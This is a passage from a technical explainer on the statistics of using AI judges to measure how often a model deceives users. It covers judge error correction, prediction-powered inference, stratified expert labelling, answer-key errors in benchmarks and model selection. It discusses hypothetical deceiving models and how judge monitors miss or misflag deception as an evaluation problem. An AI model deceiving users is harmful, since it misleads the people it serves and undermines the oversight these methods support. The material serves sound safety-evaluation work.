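### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose a model deceives users in 0.1% of conversations, and a better judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The judge flags 0.1% × 90% + 99.9% × 1% = 1.09% of conversations. In 10,000 conversations, that is about 109 flags, made up of 9 deceptions and 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flags are correct.

The judge is still useful for finding deceptions, since experts could find nine of the ten by reading the 109 flagged transcripts instead of all 10,000. Estimating the rate of deception from its flags is much harder. If the evaluator believes the false-positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, her corrected estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If she believes it is 1.1%, her estimate is slightly below zero. A much larger error in the sensitivity, such as believing it is 80% instead of 90%, would only change the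 estimate from 0.10% to 0.11%.

To estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, she would need expert labels on about 9,900 acceptable outputs. With that many expert labels, she could count the deceptions directly and estimate their rate with a standard error of 0.03 points, whereas the corrected judge's standard error would stay at or above 0.11 points however many outputs it graded. Correcting the judge is worthwhile for rare behaviour only if she can learn the false-positive rate without collecting that many new expert labels, for example from a large set of similar outputs that she already knows to be acceptable.

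### A reversed ranking

The judge in the opening example ranked A and B correctly only as long as its error rates were the same for both. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% for both, but its false-positive rate is 3% on A and 1% on B, perhaps because A writes in a style that the judge tends to flag. It flags 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 3% = 4.7% of A's transcripts and 0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 1% = 3.7% of B's. A now looks worse, although it is safer. With 10,000 transcripts each, the difference is almost four standard errors, so a significance test would support the wrong conclusion.

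Correcting both models' rates with one set of error rates does not help. If the evaluator pools her expert labels and uses the average false-positive rate of 2%, the corrected rates are 3.1% for A and 1.9% for B, and the gap is slightly wider than before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines shared calibration and the conditions under which a corrected comparison has the wrong sign. The evaluator can fix this by estimating the error rates separately for each model, which requires expert labels for each.

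Such differences are plausible. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* cites studies in which judges gave higher grades to models from their own family and to longer answers. It proposes Bayesian generalised linear models, which estimate the AI models' performance and the graders' errors together. For pass-or-fail grades, the log-odds of a flag can be a sum of terms, for example one for the AI model under test and one for whether the grader is a person or a program. The evaluator could add a term for the combination of the two. In the reversed ranking, switching from experts to the judge raises the log-odds of a flag by 0.89 for A and by 0.21 for B, so the combination term is 0.68.

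The framework lets the evaluator detect the problem only with enough expert labels. With 2 deceptions among A's labels and 3 among B's, the combination term has a standard error of about 0.9, so the evaluator could not distinguish 0.68 from zero.

### When the judge's labels are all there is

Without expert labels, the evaluator could not work out A's true rate of deception from the 6.5% of conversations that the judge flags. A might deceive in 2% of conversations, as above. It might also never deceive, if the judge flags 6.5% of acceptable answers, or deceive in 13% of conversations, if the judge catches half of them and raises no false alarms. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data, so A's rate is not identifiable here, however many transcripts the judge grades.

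If the evaluator assumes that the judge has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the range for A's rate narrows to between 1.6% and 8.1%. That would be enough to conclude that A sometimes deceives, but not to rank it against B.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for judges that look at two answers and pick the better one. Such judges often favour elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to estimate this preference from the comparisons and subtract it. The usual statistical model sets the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b at

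(q_a − q_b) + c(x_a − x_b) + κ,

where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer it sees first. If we raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lower c by the same amount, all the predicted choices stay the same. When an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time, it may be better by one unit of log-odds, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased by one unit. The order preference κ does not have this problem, because the evaluator can show the same pair in both orders.

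Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of real verdicts. They fixed c at a range of values, re-estimated all the qualities each time, and measured how well the model fitted. The fit was the same at every value of c in all 48 sets, and this remained true when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. Any "debiased" score from such data therefore depends on the prior, which in effect assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated.

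Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration at random, so the assumption held by design. Each set contained 30 answers, 5 of them fully correct, and they measured the share of those 5 that the judge ranked at the top. For five fairly capable but biased judges, the correction raised that share by 0.20 to 0.32; for Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Only two of the five judges had enough sets for a significant result. Most of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked all five correct answers at the top without correction, but they were tested on three sets at most.

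On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tend to be better. The correction therefore removed part of the quality signal, and the share of top summaries recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, the share of top answers recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which also rewards detail and so may share the judge's bias. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

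Xu and colleagues use a small number of trusted comparisons, called anchors, to test whether to apply the correction. The evaluator applies it only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. With 5 anchors, the correction wrongly passed the test in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with 10 or more it never did. However, the trials reused the same 60 sets of answers, so the 95% upper bound on the share of sets where the test could go wrong is 6%. Where the correction would have helped, it passed only 22% of the time with 5 anchors and 59% with 40.

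Alternatively, the judge can compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The two versions have the same quality, so the judge's choice between them measures c directly. With this design, the comparisons did contain information about c, and larger sets contained more of it. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects that a judge dislikes A's style could rewrite B's transcripts in that style and see whether the judge flags more of them. She would have to be sure that the rewriting did not make the answers more or less deceptive.

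### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes the evaluator needs to know only whether A's rate is below a limit, say 5%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert this limit into the share of transcripts the judge would flag. If the judge has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, a model that deceives in exactly 5% of conversations would have 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75% of its transcripts flagged. A passes if its flagged share is at least 1.645 standard errors below 8.75%, which gives a 5% risk of passing a model whose true rate is at the limit. The standard error includes the uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which the evaluator estimates from her expert labels.

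If she knew both error rates exactly, the cut-off for the flagged share would be 8.3%, and A would pass comfortably at 6.5%. But she estimated them from 2 bad and 98 acceptable transcripts, and allowing for that uncertainty lowers the cut-off to 4.6%, so A fails.

Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which this test is more likely than one using only the human labels to pass a safe model. The condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. With a limit of 5% and a true failure rate of 2%, their condition implies that a judge with no false positives would need a sensitivity above 86%, and a judge that caught every deception would need a false-positive rate below about 2%. The evaluator's judge meets neither requirement.

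Feng and colleagues' main simulation used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a failure-rate limit of 25%. They varied the true failure rate from 1% to 50% and ran 1,000 trials at each setting. They then ran their test on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot answers with human safety labels. Their test did better than one using only human labels when the judge was good, and worse when the judge was poor. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually did better than either. All of these tests did worse than a version of Feng and colleagues' test that was given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues accept the loss of statistical power because their method shows what is wrong with the judge.

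In their abstract, Feng and colleagues claim a guaranteed limit on the risk of passing an unsafe model, but their theorem is approximate. The actual risk can exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the numbers of bad and acceptable human-labelled outputs grow. With only two bad outputs, the guarantee provides little assurance. If the judge caught both, its estimated sensitivity would be 100% with no apparent uncertainty. The textbook interval had the same fault when it had zero width after 0 successes in 10 runs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may not hold when failures are rare or when there are fewer than about five calibration examples.

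An example from Feng and colleagues shows how a small calibration set can mislead. A classifier of hateful posts had an error rate of 41%, above the limit of 30%. In one sample of 25 human-labelled posts, the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications, so its false-positive rate was estimated at 53%. Given that estimate, the judge would be expected to flag 67% of the outputs of a classifier at the limit. It flagged only 45% of this classifier's outputs, so the classifier passed the test. In three other samples of 25, the estimated false-positive rate was 0%, 8% and 16%. They picked these samples to illustrate different outcomes, so the samples do not show how often such errors happen.

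### Putting limits on the judge's errors

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method aimed at extreme estimates like these. It uses maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable, to estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together from both the expert labels and the judge's labels. Each error rate must stay within a range, which by default is the 75% credible interval computed from the expert labels with a uniform prior.

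Suppose the judge flagged both of A's deceptive transcripts in the expert sample and 5 of the 98 acceptable ones. Its false-positive rate would have to be between 3.4% and 8.8%, and its sensitivity between 50% and 96%, so the method would no longer support the conclusion that the judge never misses a deception.

The constraint introduces some bias, because a 75% interval will often exclude the true value. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at slightly wrong values. The variance still shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias does not, so with enough labels the unconstrained method is more accurate. The bias from an error in the sensitivity is proportional to θ, and the bias from an error in the false-positive rate is proportional to 1 − θ. For A, where θ is 2%, one point of error in the false-positive rate therefore causes 49 times as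 much bias as one point in the sensitivity. Their theory does not cover the ranges they use in practice, which come from the same expert labels that the method then fits.

On real data, the constraints lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that treat all outputs alike. Sorting outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates in each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Since the mean squared error of a simple estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 110 expert labels instead of 100, and a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 140. These gains are modest, but useful when a label costs hundreds of dollars.

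### Errors in the answer key

All these methods treat the expert labels as correct, so they can at best make the judge agree with the experts. If the experts miss a quarter of A's deceptions, even a perfect correction will reproduce the experts' figure of 1.5%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key account for a larger share of apparent failures as models improve, just as a judge's false alarms do when real failures are rare. Suppose the key marks 5% of correct answers as wrong. A model that really fails 40% of the questions will appear to fail 43%, and only 7% of those apparent failures will come from errors in the key. A model that really fails 1% will appear to fail about 6%, and 83% of its apparent failures will come from errors in the key.

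Two prominent benchmarks turned out in 2026 to contain many such errors. In June, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised tier has 43 problems, down from 50. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. If one of the 43 reference answers is still wrong, a flawless model can score at most 97.7%.

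OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that software tests grade automatically, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% does not apply to the other tasks, because OpenAI chose the ones where faulty tests were most likely to show up. The 16% is a minimum, because the tasks OpenAI did not examine may also have faulty tests.

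The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so faulty tests may favour memory over skill. Correcting the overall score with a single false-positive rate would not account for this, since the rate differs between models.

### When experts disagree

Some labels are uncertain because competent people disagree, and a better expert would not settle the matter. For example, experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's half-truth counts as deception. Suppose that, in every 100 of A's transcripts, all experts would call 2 deceptive, 30% of experts would call another 10 deceptive, and none would call the other 88 deceptive. A's deception rate is then 2% by majority opinion and 5% when averaged across experts. The evaluator has to decide which rate she wants to estimate.

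The number of raters also affects the result. If she takes the majority verdict of a few experts chosen at random, she will sometimes draw a group in which the minority view prevails:

| Experts per transcript | Average share labelled deceptive by majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% |
| 11 | 2.8% |
| 25 | 2.2% |

An evaluator who had only one expert label each transcript would estimate the experts' average opinion, even if she wanted the majority opinion. Labelling more transcripts would not change that.

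In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how many raters are needed to compare two models. They fitted statistical models to collections of offensive or toxic posts with five ratings each, and simulated test sets with any number of posts and raters. In every simulation, one model matched the human ratings closely and the other was a slightly distorted copy, so a reliable test should have found a difference. Five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common measures. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference in mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item. At the $500 an hour mentioned earlier, having 25 experts each spend an hour on each of A's 100 transcripts would cost $1.25 million.

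The best use of a fixed budget depended on the measure. More raters per item helped more than additional items when the measure was mean absolute error, but additional items helped more when it was a count of the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report a similar pattern for categorical labels, using data that include 350 chatbot conversations which 123 people rated for safety. Matching the majority verdict required more items, while capturing the range of opinion required more raters, often over 10 per item.

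Korn and Welty also found that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well, whereas the earlier study's 1,000 items with 25 raters each add up to 25,000 ratings. Neither figure is a general rule, because the two studies used different measures and data, and the number needed also depends on how different the models are. Homan and colleagues had to assume that the ratings of each item roughly follow a bell curve, because five ratings give little information about how opinions on it are distributed.

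An evaluator with money for 100 expert labels could start by having several experts grade the same ten transcripts for deception. If they nearly always agree, she should spend the rest of the money on new transcripts, each graded by one expert. If they often disagree, she needs to define deception more precisely, or decide whose opinion counts, before she buys more labels.

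## Combining a few trusted labels with many automated ones

For model A, the evaluator's 10,000 judge labels give a precise but biased estimate of the model's rate, while the 100 expert labels give an unbiased but imprecise one. Shen and colleagues note that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's labels as true or try to improve them with rules of thumb, such as combining several prompts. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses expert labels only to measure the judge's errors. The evaluator can instead start from the expert estimate and use the judge's labels to reduce that estimate's sampling error.

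Unless stated otherwise, this section uses the better judge from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.78% of A's transcripts.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *Science* in 2023. To apply it, the evaluator first averages the judge's labels over the 9,900 transcripts that only the judge has graded, which gives about 2.78%. She then measures the judge's mean error on the 100 trusted transcripts. Suppose the experts found 2 deceptions there, and the judge flagged both of them plus one acceptable answer. The judge's rate is then 3% and the experts' is 2%, so the mean error is 1 percentage point. Subtracting this error from the first average gives an estimate of about 1.78%.

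This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the experts graded a random sample. The first average estimates the judge's flag rate, and the second estimates how far that flag rate is from the true rate. The evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate.

A bad judge does make the estimate noisier. With n trusted labels and N transcripts that only the judge has graded, the variance is

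Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − expert)/n.

The first term is tiny when N is 9,900. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. The standard error for A is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 with the expert labels alone. With the weaker judge from the opening example (80% sensitivity, 5% false-positive rate), the standard error would be 2.3 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge.

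### The tuning weight

The same estimate can be written as the experts' rate plus an adjustment, which is the judge's flag rate on the other 9,900 transcripts minus its flag rate on the trusted 100. If the trusted sample has more flags than usual, it probably also has more deceptions than usual, so the evaluator should lower the experts' rate. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. But some flags are false alarms, so the full adjustment is often too large. A weight λ scales it down:

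estimate = ȳₙ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ),

where ȳₙ is the experts' rate, f̄ₙ is the judge's flag rate on the trusted transcripts, and f̄_N is its flag rate on the others. Setting λ to 0 gives the experts' estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the version of PPI above. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two flag rates are equal on average. The variance is

Var(y)/n + λ² Var(f)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(y, f)/n.

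This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f) / [Var(f)(1 + n/N)]. Substituting that value gives

Var(y)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. The first factor is the variance of the experts' estimate, so the best weight never makes the estimate less precise. However many outputs the judge grades, it can't reduce the variance by more than a share ρ².

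For A, Var(y) is 0.0196, Var(f) is 0.0270 and the covariance is 0.0174, so ρ² is about 0.57 and the best λ is 0.64. In the example above, the estimate becomes 2% + 0.64 × (2.78% − 3%), or 1.86%. Using the judge cuts the variance to 43% of its original value, so 100 trusted labels give the same precision as about 230 would without the judge. The standard error falls from 1.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

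That is still too imprecise to separate A's 2% from B's 3%. If the judge has the same error rates on B, the standard error of the difference between the models is 1.4 points, down from 2.2, but the true gap is 1 point. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the evaluator would need about 1,900 expert labels per model instead of 3,800.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many trusted labels a judge can save when the evaluator removes the judge's bias in the best possible way. They first proved that, for binary labels, PPI with the best weight has the lowest variance of any unbiased method that uses the same random sample of trusted labels and treats the judge as a black box. A judge can therefore multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

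Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In that case, the judge can at most double the value of the trusted labels.

In a safety evaluation, the score is the share of acceptable outputs, which is 98% for A. The theorem therefore applies to any judge that mislabels at least as many of A's transcripts as contain deception. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive and the judge makes 200 mistakes. If it misses 50 deceptions, it catches 150, and its other 150 mistakes are false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. The split is the same however many deceptions it misses, and with more than 200 mistakes, more than half of the flags are wrong. The squared correlation is

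ρ² = (share of flags that are correct − θ)/(1 − θ) × (sensitivity − f)/(1 − f),

where θ is the base rate and f is the flagged share. If at most half of the flags are correct, the first fraction can't exceed one half. The second can't exceed 1, so for a judge that does better than guessing, ρ² is at most one half.

With the better judge, PPI gains more than a factor of two on A because the judge mislabels only 1.18% of the transcripts, fewer than the 2% in which A deceives. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, PPI can gain at most a factor of 2/ε. Here ε is 0.59, so the limit is 3.4, and the actual gain is 2.3. The weaker judge mislabels 5.3% of A's transcripts, so the limit of two applies, and 100 trusted labels combined with its labels give an estimate only as precise as 122 trusted labels would alone.

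Dorner and colleagues had in mind tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so a new model is likely to be better than its judge. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to safety, because a judge may easily recognise misbehaviour that a model rarely commits. But the judge's error rate still has to be below the model's failure rate, which gets harder as models become safer. If a model deceived users in 0.1% of conversations, the better judge's ρ² would be 0.07, and combining its labels with 100 trusted ones would give an estimate about as precise as 108 trusted labels alone.

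A high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge is useful. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the experts on 98% of A's transcripts, but it wouldn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues measured ρ² between judges' verdicts and reference labels and used it to compute the largest possible gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where human experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier applications of PPI to model evaluation, including Boyeau and colleagues' *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), rarely increased the effective sample size by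 more than 50%.

Most of these judges are now old, and a current model would make fewer mistakes on the same questions. That would change ρ², but the theorem would still hold.

### Ways around the limit

In 2026, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derived the same optimum from a more general statistical theory. An evaluator can therefore get a larger gain from the same judge only by changing one of the theorem's assumptions.

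Evaluators can use the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU, using the probabilities that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to each answer. The gain rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also proved a version of the limit for judges that report confidence.

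The evaluator could also accept some bias to reduce variance, as Shen and colleagues do when they restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. The theorem doesn't cover biased estimates. She could also choose which outputs the experts label instead of sampling them at random, which can help a great deal when the behaviour is rare.

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) cite the limit and take a different approach that needs no trusted labels. They measure how much a judge's scores change when an irrelevant feature changes, such as the formatting of the answers. They then shrink the scores and add random noise so that the resulting score changes are unlikely to exceed a set tolerance. With four judges on one chat benchmark, the adjusted scores had a 61% to 99% correlation with the original rankings. This limits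 the influence of irrelevant features on a judge's scores, but a judge that consistently overlooks a kind of deception would still overlook it.

### Modelling the judge's errors instead

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which models the judge's errors explicitly, is always less precise than unweighted PPI in large samples unless the judge is perfect, as *Efficient Inference* proves. PPI with the best weight is at least as precise as either. These are the standard errors for A with 100 expert labels:

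| Method | Judge with 80% sensitivity, 5% false positives | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| PPI, best λ | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Explicit modelling can be as precise as PPI. When samples are large, maximum likelihood, to which Shen and colleagues add their limits, is as precise as PPI with the best weight.

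In simulations with 2,000 outputs and 20 to 200 human labels, all the corrected methods had coverage close to the intended 90%, except that Rogan–Gladen intervals were often too wide. When the judge had a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, they were about ten times as wide as those from weighted PPI.

The paper also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. It used human votes for 10% of the comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, and labels from an AI judge, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, for the rest. Intervals from the judges' uncorrected labels had 0% coverage in some cases. Weighted PPI and maximum likelihood gave coverage close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But each pair of models had only 41 to 49 human votes,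 which alone would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide when the two models win about equally often. The judges' labels therefore seem to have added nothing, and some judges were barely better than chance.

An explicit model is better when the evaluator already has good information about the judge's errors. If she knew the better judge's error rates on A exactly, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have a standard error of 0.18 points, one fifth that of weighted PPI, which cannot use this information.

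### Tests and recommendations from evalstats

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that applies PPI to confidence intervals and nine common significance tests. The package estimates the weight λ from the labelled data, then shrinks it because an estimate from few labels is unstable.

Arawjo tested each of the nine methods in 2,046 simulated scenarios where the groups did not really differ but the judge was biased, often in several ways at once. When the human labels came from a random sample, the corrected tests found a false difference about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. In a further 717,600 simulated analyses, where the software chose the methods, its 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

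Tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences that did not exist. For scores on a five-point scale, these errors were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random noise. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but with a strongly biased judge and an agreement (Cohen's κ) of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a false difference.

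One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average scores from six language-model judges did differ significantly (p = 0.0002), even though the judges' agreement with the raters was "substantial" by the usual standard. Correcting the judges' scores with 30 human labels per topic removed the significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of essays to label, and 3.7% of them led to a false finding.

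Arawjo recommends correcting the judge's scores even when agreement looks good, and choosing at random which outputs humans label. The correction should exclude any labels the evaluator used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge will make fewer mistakes on the outputs they cover than on new ones.

Arawjo also recommends a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes trusted labels worth about 1.5 times as much, and advises against using one with a ρ² below 0.2. On A, the better judge meets the recommendation with a ρ² of 0.57, while the weaker one falls below the lower limit at 0.18. The software requires at least 15 human labels per model, and he advises collecting at least 30. Both sample sizes are much too small for a rare behaviour. If the base rate of deception is 2%, a sample of 30 labels contains no deceptions 55% of the time.

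### Two deceptions in a hundred labels

Even 100 labels are too few for the method to work reliably at a 2% rate. The standard error of 0.9 points assumes the evaluator knows the best λ, but in practice she has to estimate both λ and the standard error from about two deceptions and one false alarm.

In 13% of samples, the experts find no deceptions. The estimated covariance is then zero, so λ is zero and the estimate is 0% with a standard error of zero. In another 26% of samples, the experts find at least one deception and the judge agrees with them on all 100 transcripts. The judge then appears perfect, and the evaluator gets an interval of about 2.5% to 3.1%, which is close to the uncorrected flag rate and excludes the true value.

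Direct calculation shows that the usual 95% interval, 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the estimate, contains A's true rate only about 61% of the time. The textbook interval from the experts' labels alone contains it 87% of the time. Adding a good judge therefore makes the estimate more precise on average but the reported uncertainty less trustworthy. The simulations in *Efficient Inference* would not have revealed this problem because they only used base rates from 10% to 90%.

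When the judge and the experts agree on every output in the trusted set, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs, one where the judge raises a false alarm and one where it misses a failure. If the experts and the judge had both flagged the same 2 of A's 100 transcripts, this would raise the standard error from under 0.2 percentage points to about 1.3. The precaution is sensible, but most of the reported uncertainty then comes from invented data. If the evaluator has to defend an upper limit, she would be safer using the Clopper–Pearson interval from the expert labels alone.

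### Which outputs to send to experts

The judge can also help the experts choose which transcripts to review. It flags about 278 of A's 10,000 transcripts, and about 180 of those flagged are deceptive. It misses about 20 deceptive transcripts among the other 9,722. A random sample of 100 transcripts would include only about three flagged ones.

In stratified labelling, the evaluator divides the transcripts into groups, has experts label a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its size. With two groups, the estimate is

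2.78% × (deceptive share among flagged) + 97.22% × (deceptive share among unflagged).

The most efficient allocation assigns labels to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. For A, this means labelling 23 flagged and 77 unflagged transcripts. Experts are then about ten times as likely to see a given flagged transcript as a given unflagged one, but most labels still go to the unflagged group because it is much larger.

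| Use of the expert labels | Standard error for A with 100 labels | Labels per model to detect the gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, experts alone | 1.4 points | 3,800 |
| Random sample with weighted PPI | 0.9 | 1,900 |
| Stratified by the judge's flag | 0.6 | 840 |

This is well over a factor of two, but it doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that the items to label are chosen at random. They note that choosing them differently could do better, but they found little benefit from applying PPI separately within each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. With Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, the gain exceeded a factor of two in only 6 subjects. Stratifying by the judge's verdict helps much more here because deceptions are rare and most of them are in one small group.

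Each labelled transcript has to be weighted by the number of transcripts it represents, about 12 for a flagged one and 126 for an unflagged one. About 15 of the 100 labelled transcripts would be deceptive, so without weights A's rate would look like 15% instead of 2%.

Active labelling extends this idea by giving each output its own chance of reaching an expert, based on how uncertain its label is. If the judge reports probabilities and they are accurate, the best chance is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the probability that the output is deceptive. An output with a probability of 50% should then be about five times as likely to reach an expert as one with a probability of 1%. *Efficient Inference* gives a formula that covers such unequal chances. The estimate is the average, over all outputs, of

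m + (R/π)(y − m),

where π is the output's chance of being labelled, R is 1 if an expert labelled it and 0 otherwise, and y is the expert's label. If m is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when m is inaccurate, because R/π averages 1. The evaluator has to record every π, and none of them can be zero, because the experts would then never find deceptions of that kind.

Very small chances of being labelled are risky too. If an output with a 1 in 1,000 chance is selected and turns out to be a deception the judge missed, it counts for 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and raises the estimate by about 10 percentage points. A minimum chance for every output is therefore sensible, even though it makes the labelling less efficient in theory.

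Stratified labelling has a milder version of this problem. About 85% of the time, the experts find no deceptions among the 77 unflagged transcripts. The estimate then averages 1.8%, with a reported standard error of only about 0.3 points, even though finding one deception would raise the estimate by 1.3 points. Deceptions that the judge can't recognise could also still be fairly common when the experts find none, since the one-sided 95% upper bound on their share of unflagged transcripts is 3.8%. An evaluator worried about such deceptions should send more unflagged transcripts to the experts than the efficient allocation suggests.

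*Metric Match* proposes a way to choose which outputs humans label when measuring how well a judge agrees with them. The method draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and computes how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. Humans then label the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement across all outputs. Across 15 data sets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, which would save about a third of the labels. The method could help an evaluator decide whether a judge is good enough to use. The same labels are unsuitable for estimating a model's failure rate with PPI, because they are not a random sample and the evaluator doesn't know each output's chance of being chosen.

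## Ranking models and selecting one

Combining expert and judge labels makes the estimated rates more precise, but the evaluator still has to decide between A and B. Estimating each model's rate, ranking several models and choosing one are different tasks. A correct ranking has to order every pair of models correctly, which is hard when many are nearly equal. To choose well, the evaluator only has to pick a model about as good as the best.

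Selection regret is how much worse the chosen model is than the best one available. If the evaluator chooses B, her regret is 1 percentage point, or 10,000 extra deceptions in a million conversations. If she chooses A, her regret is zero, even if her estimates of both rates are poor.

A nearly correct ordering can lead to a bad choice. Suppose five models deceive users in 1%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9% of conversations. One ranking method swaps the first two and gets the rest right. Its Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is 0.8, but picking its top model gives a regret of 5 percentage points. Another method puts the best model first and reverses the other four. Its τ is −0.2, but picking its top model gives zero regret.

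Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, measured how often the better-scoring of two ranking methods chooses the less accurate model. They compared six methods for choosing among 43 vision–language models, which match images to text, for a new task such as recognising traffic signs. The methods used only a description of the task and the models' accuracy on other tasks. Across 22 tasks, when the score was the share of the true top five that a method recovered, the better-scoring method chose the worse model in 25.7% of comparisons. When the score was Kendall's τ within the top five, it did so in 43.1%, close to the 50% expected from chance.

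Kwon and colleagues propose a method that minimises average regret on similar tasks. The models it chose were on average 4.7 points less accurate than the best model. The gap was 7.1 to 7.4 points for four earlier methods, and 5.8 for simply picking the model with the highest average accuracy on the other tasks. The disagreement rates depend on which methods Kwon and colleagues compared, and two of the six were their own, designed to minimise regret. Their version of τ also leaves out most of the 43 models, so a correlation over the full list might disagree with regret less often.

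### How many labels separate two models

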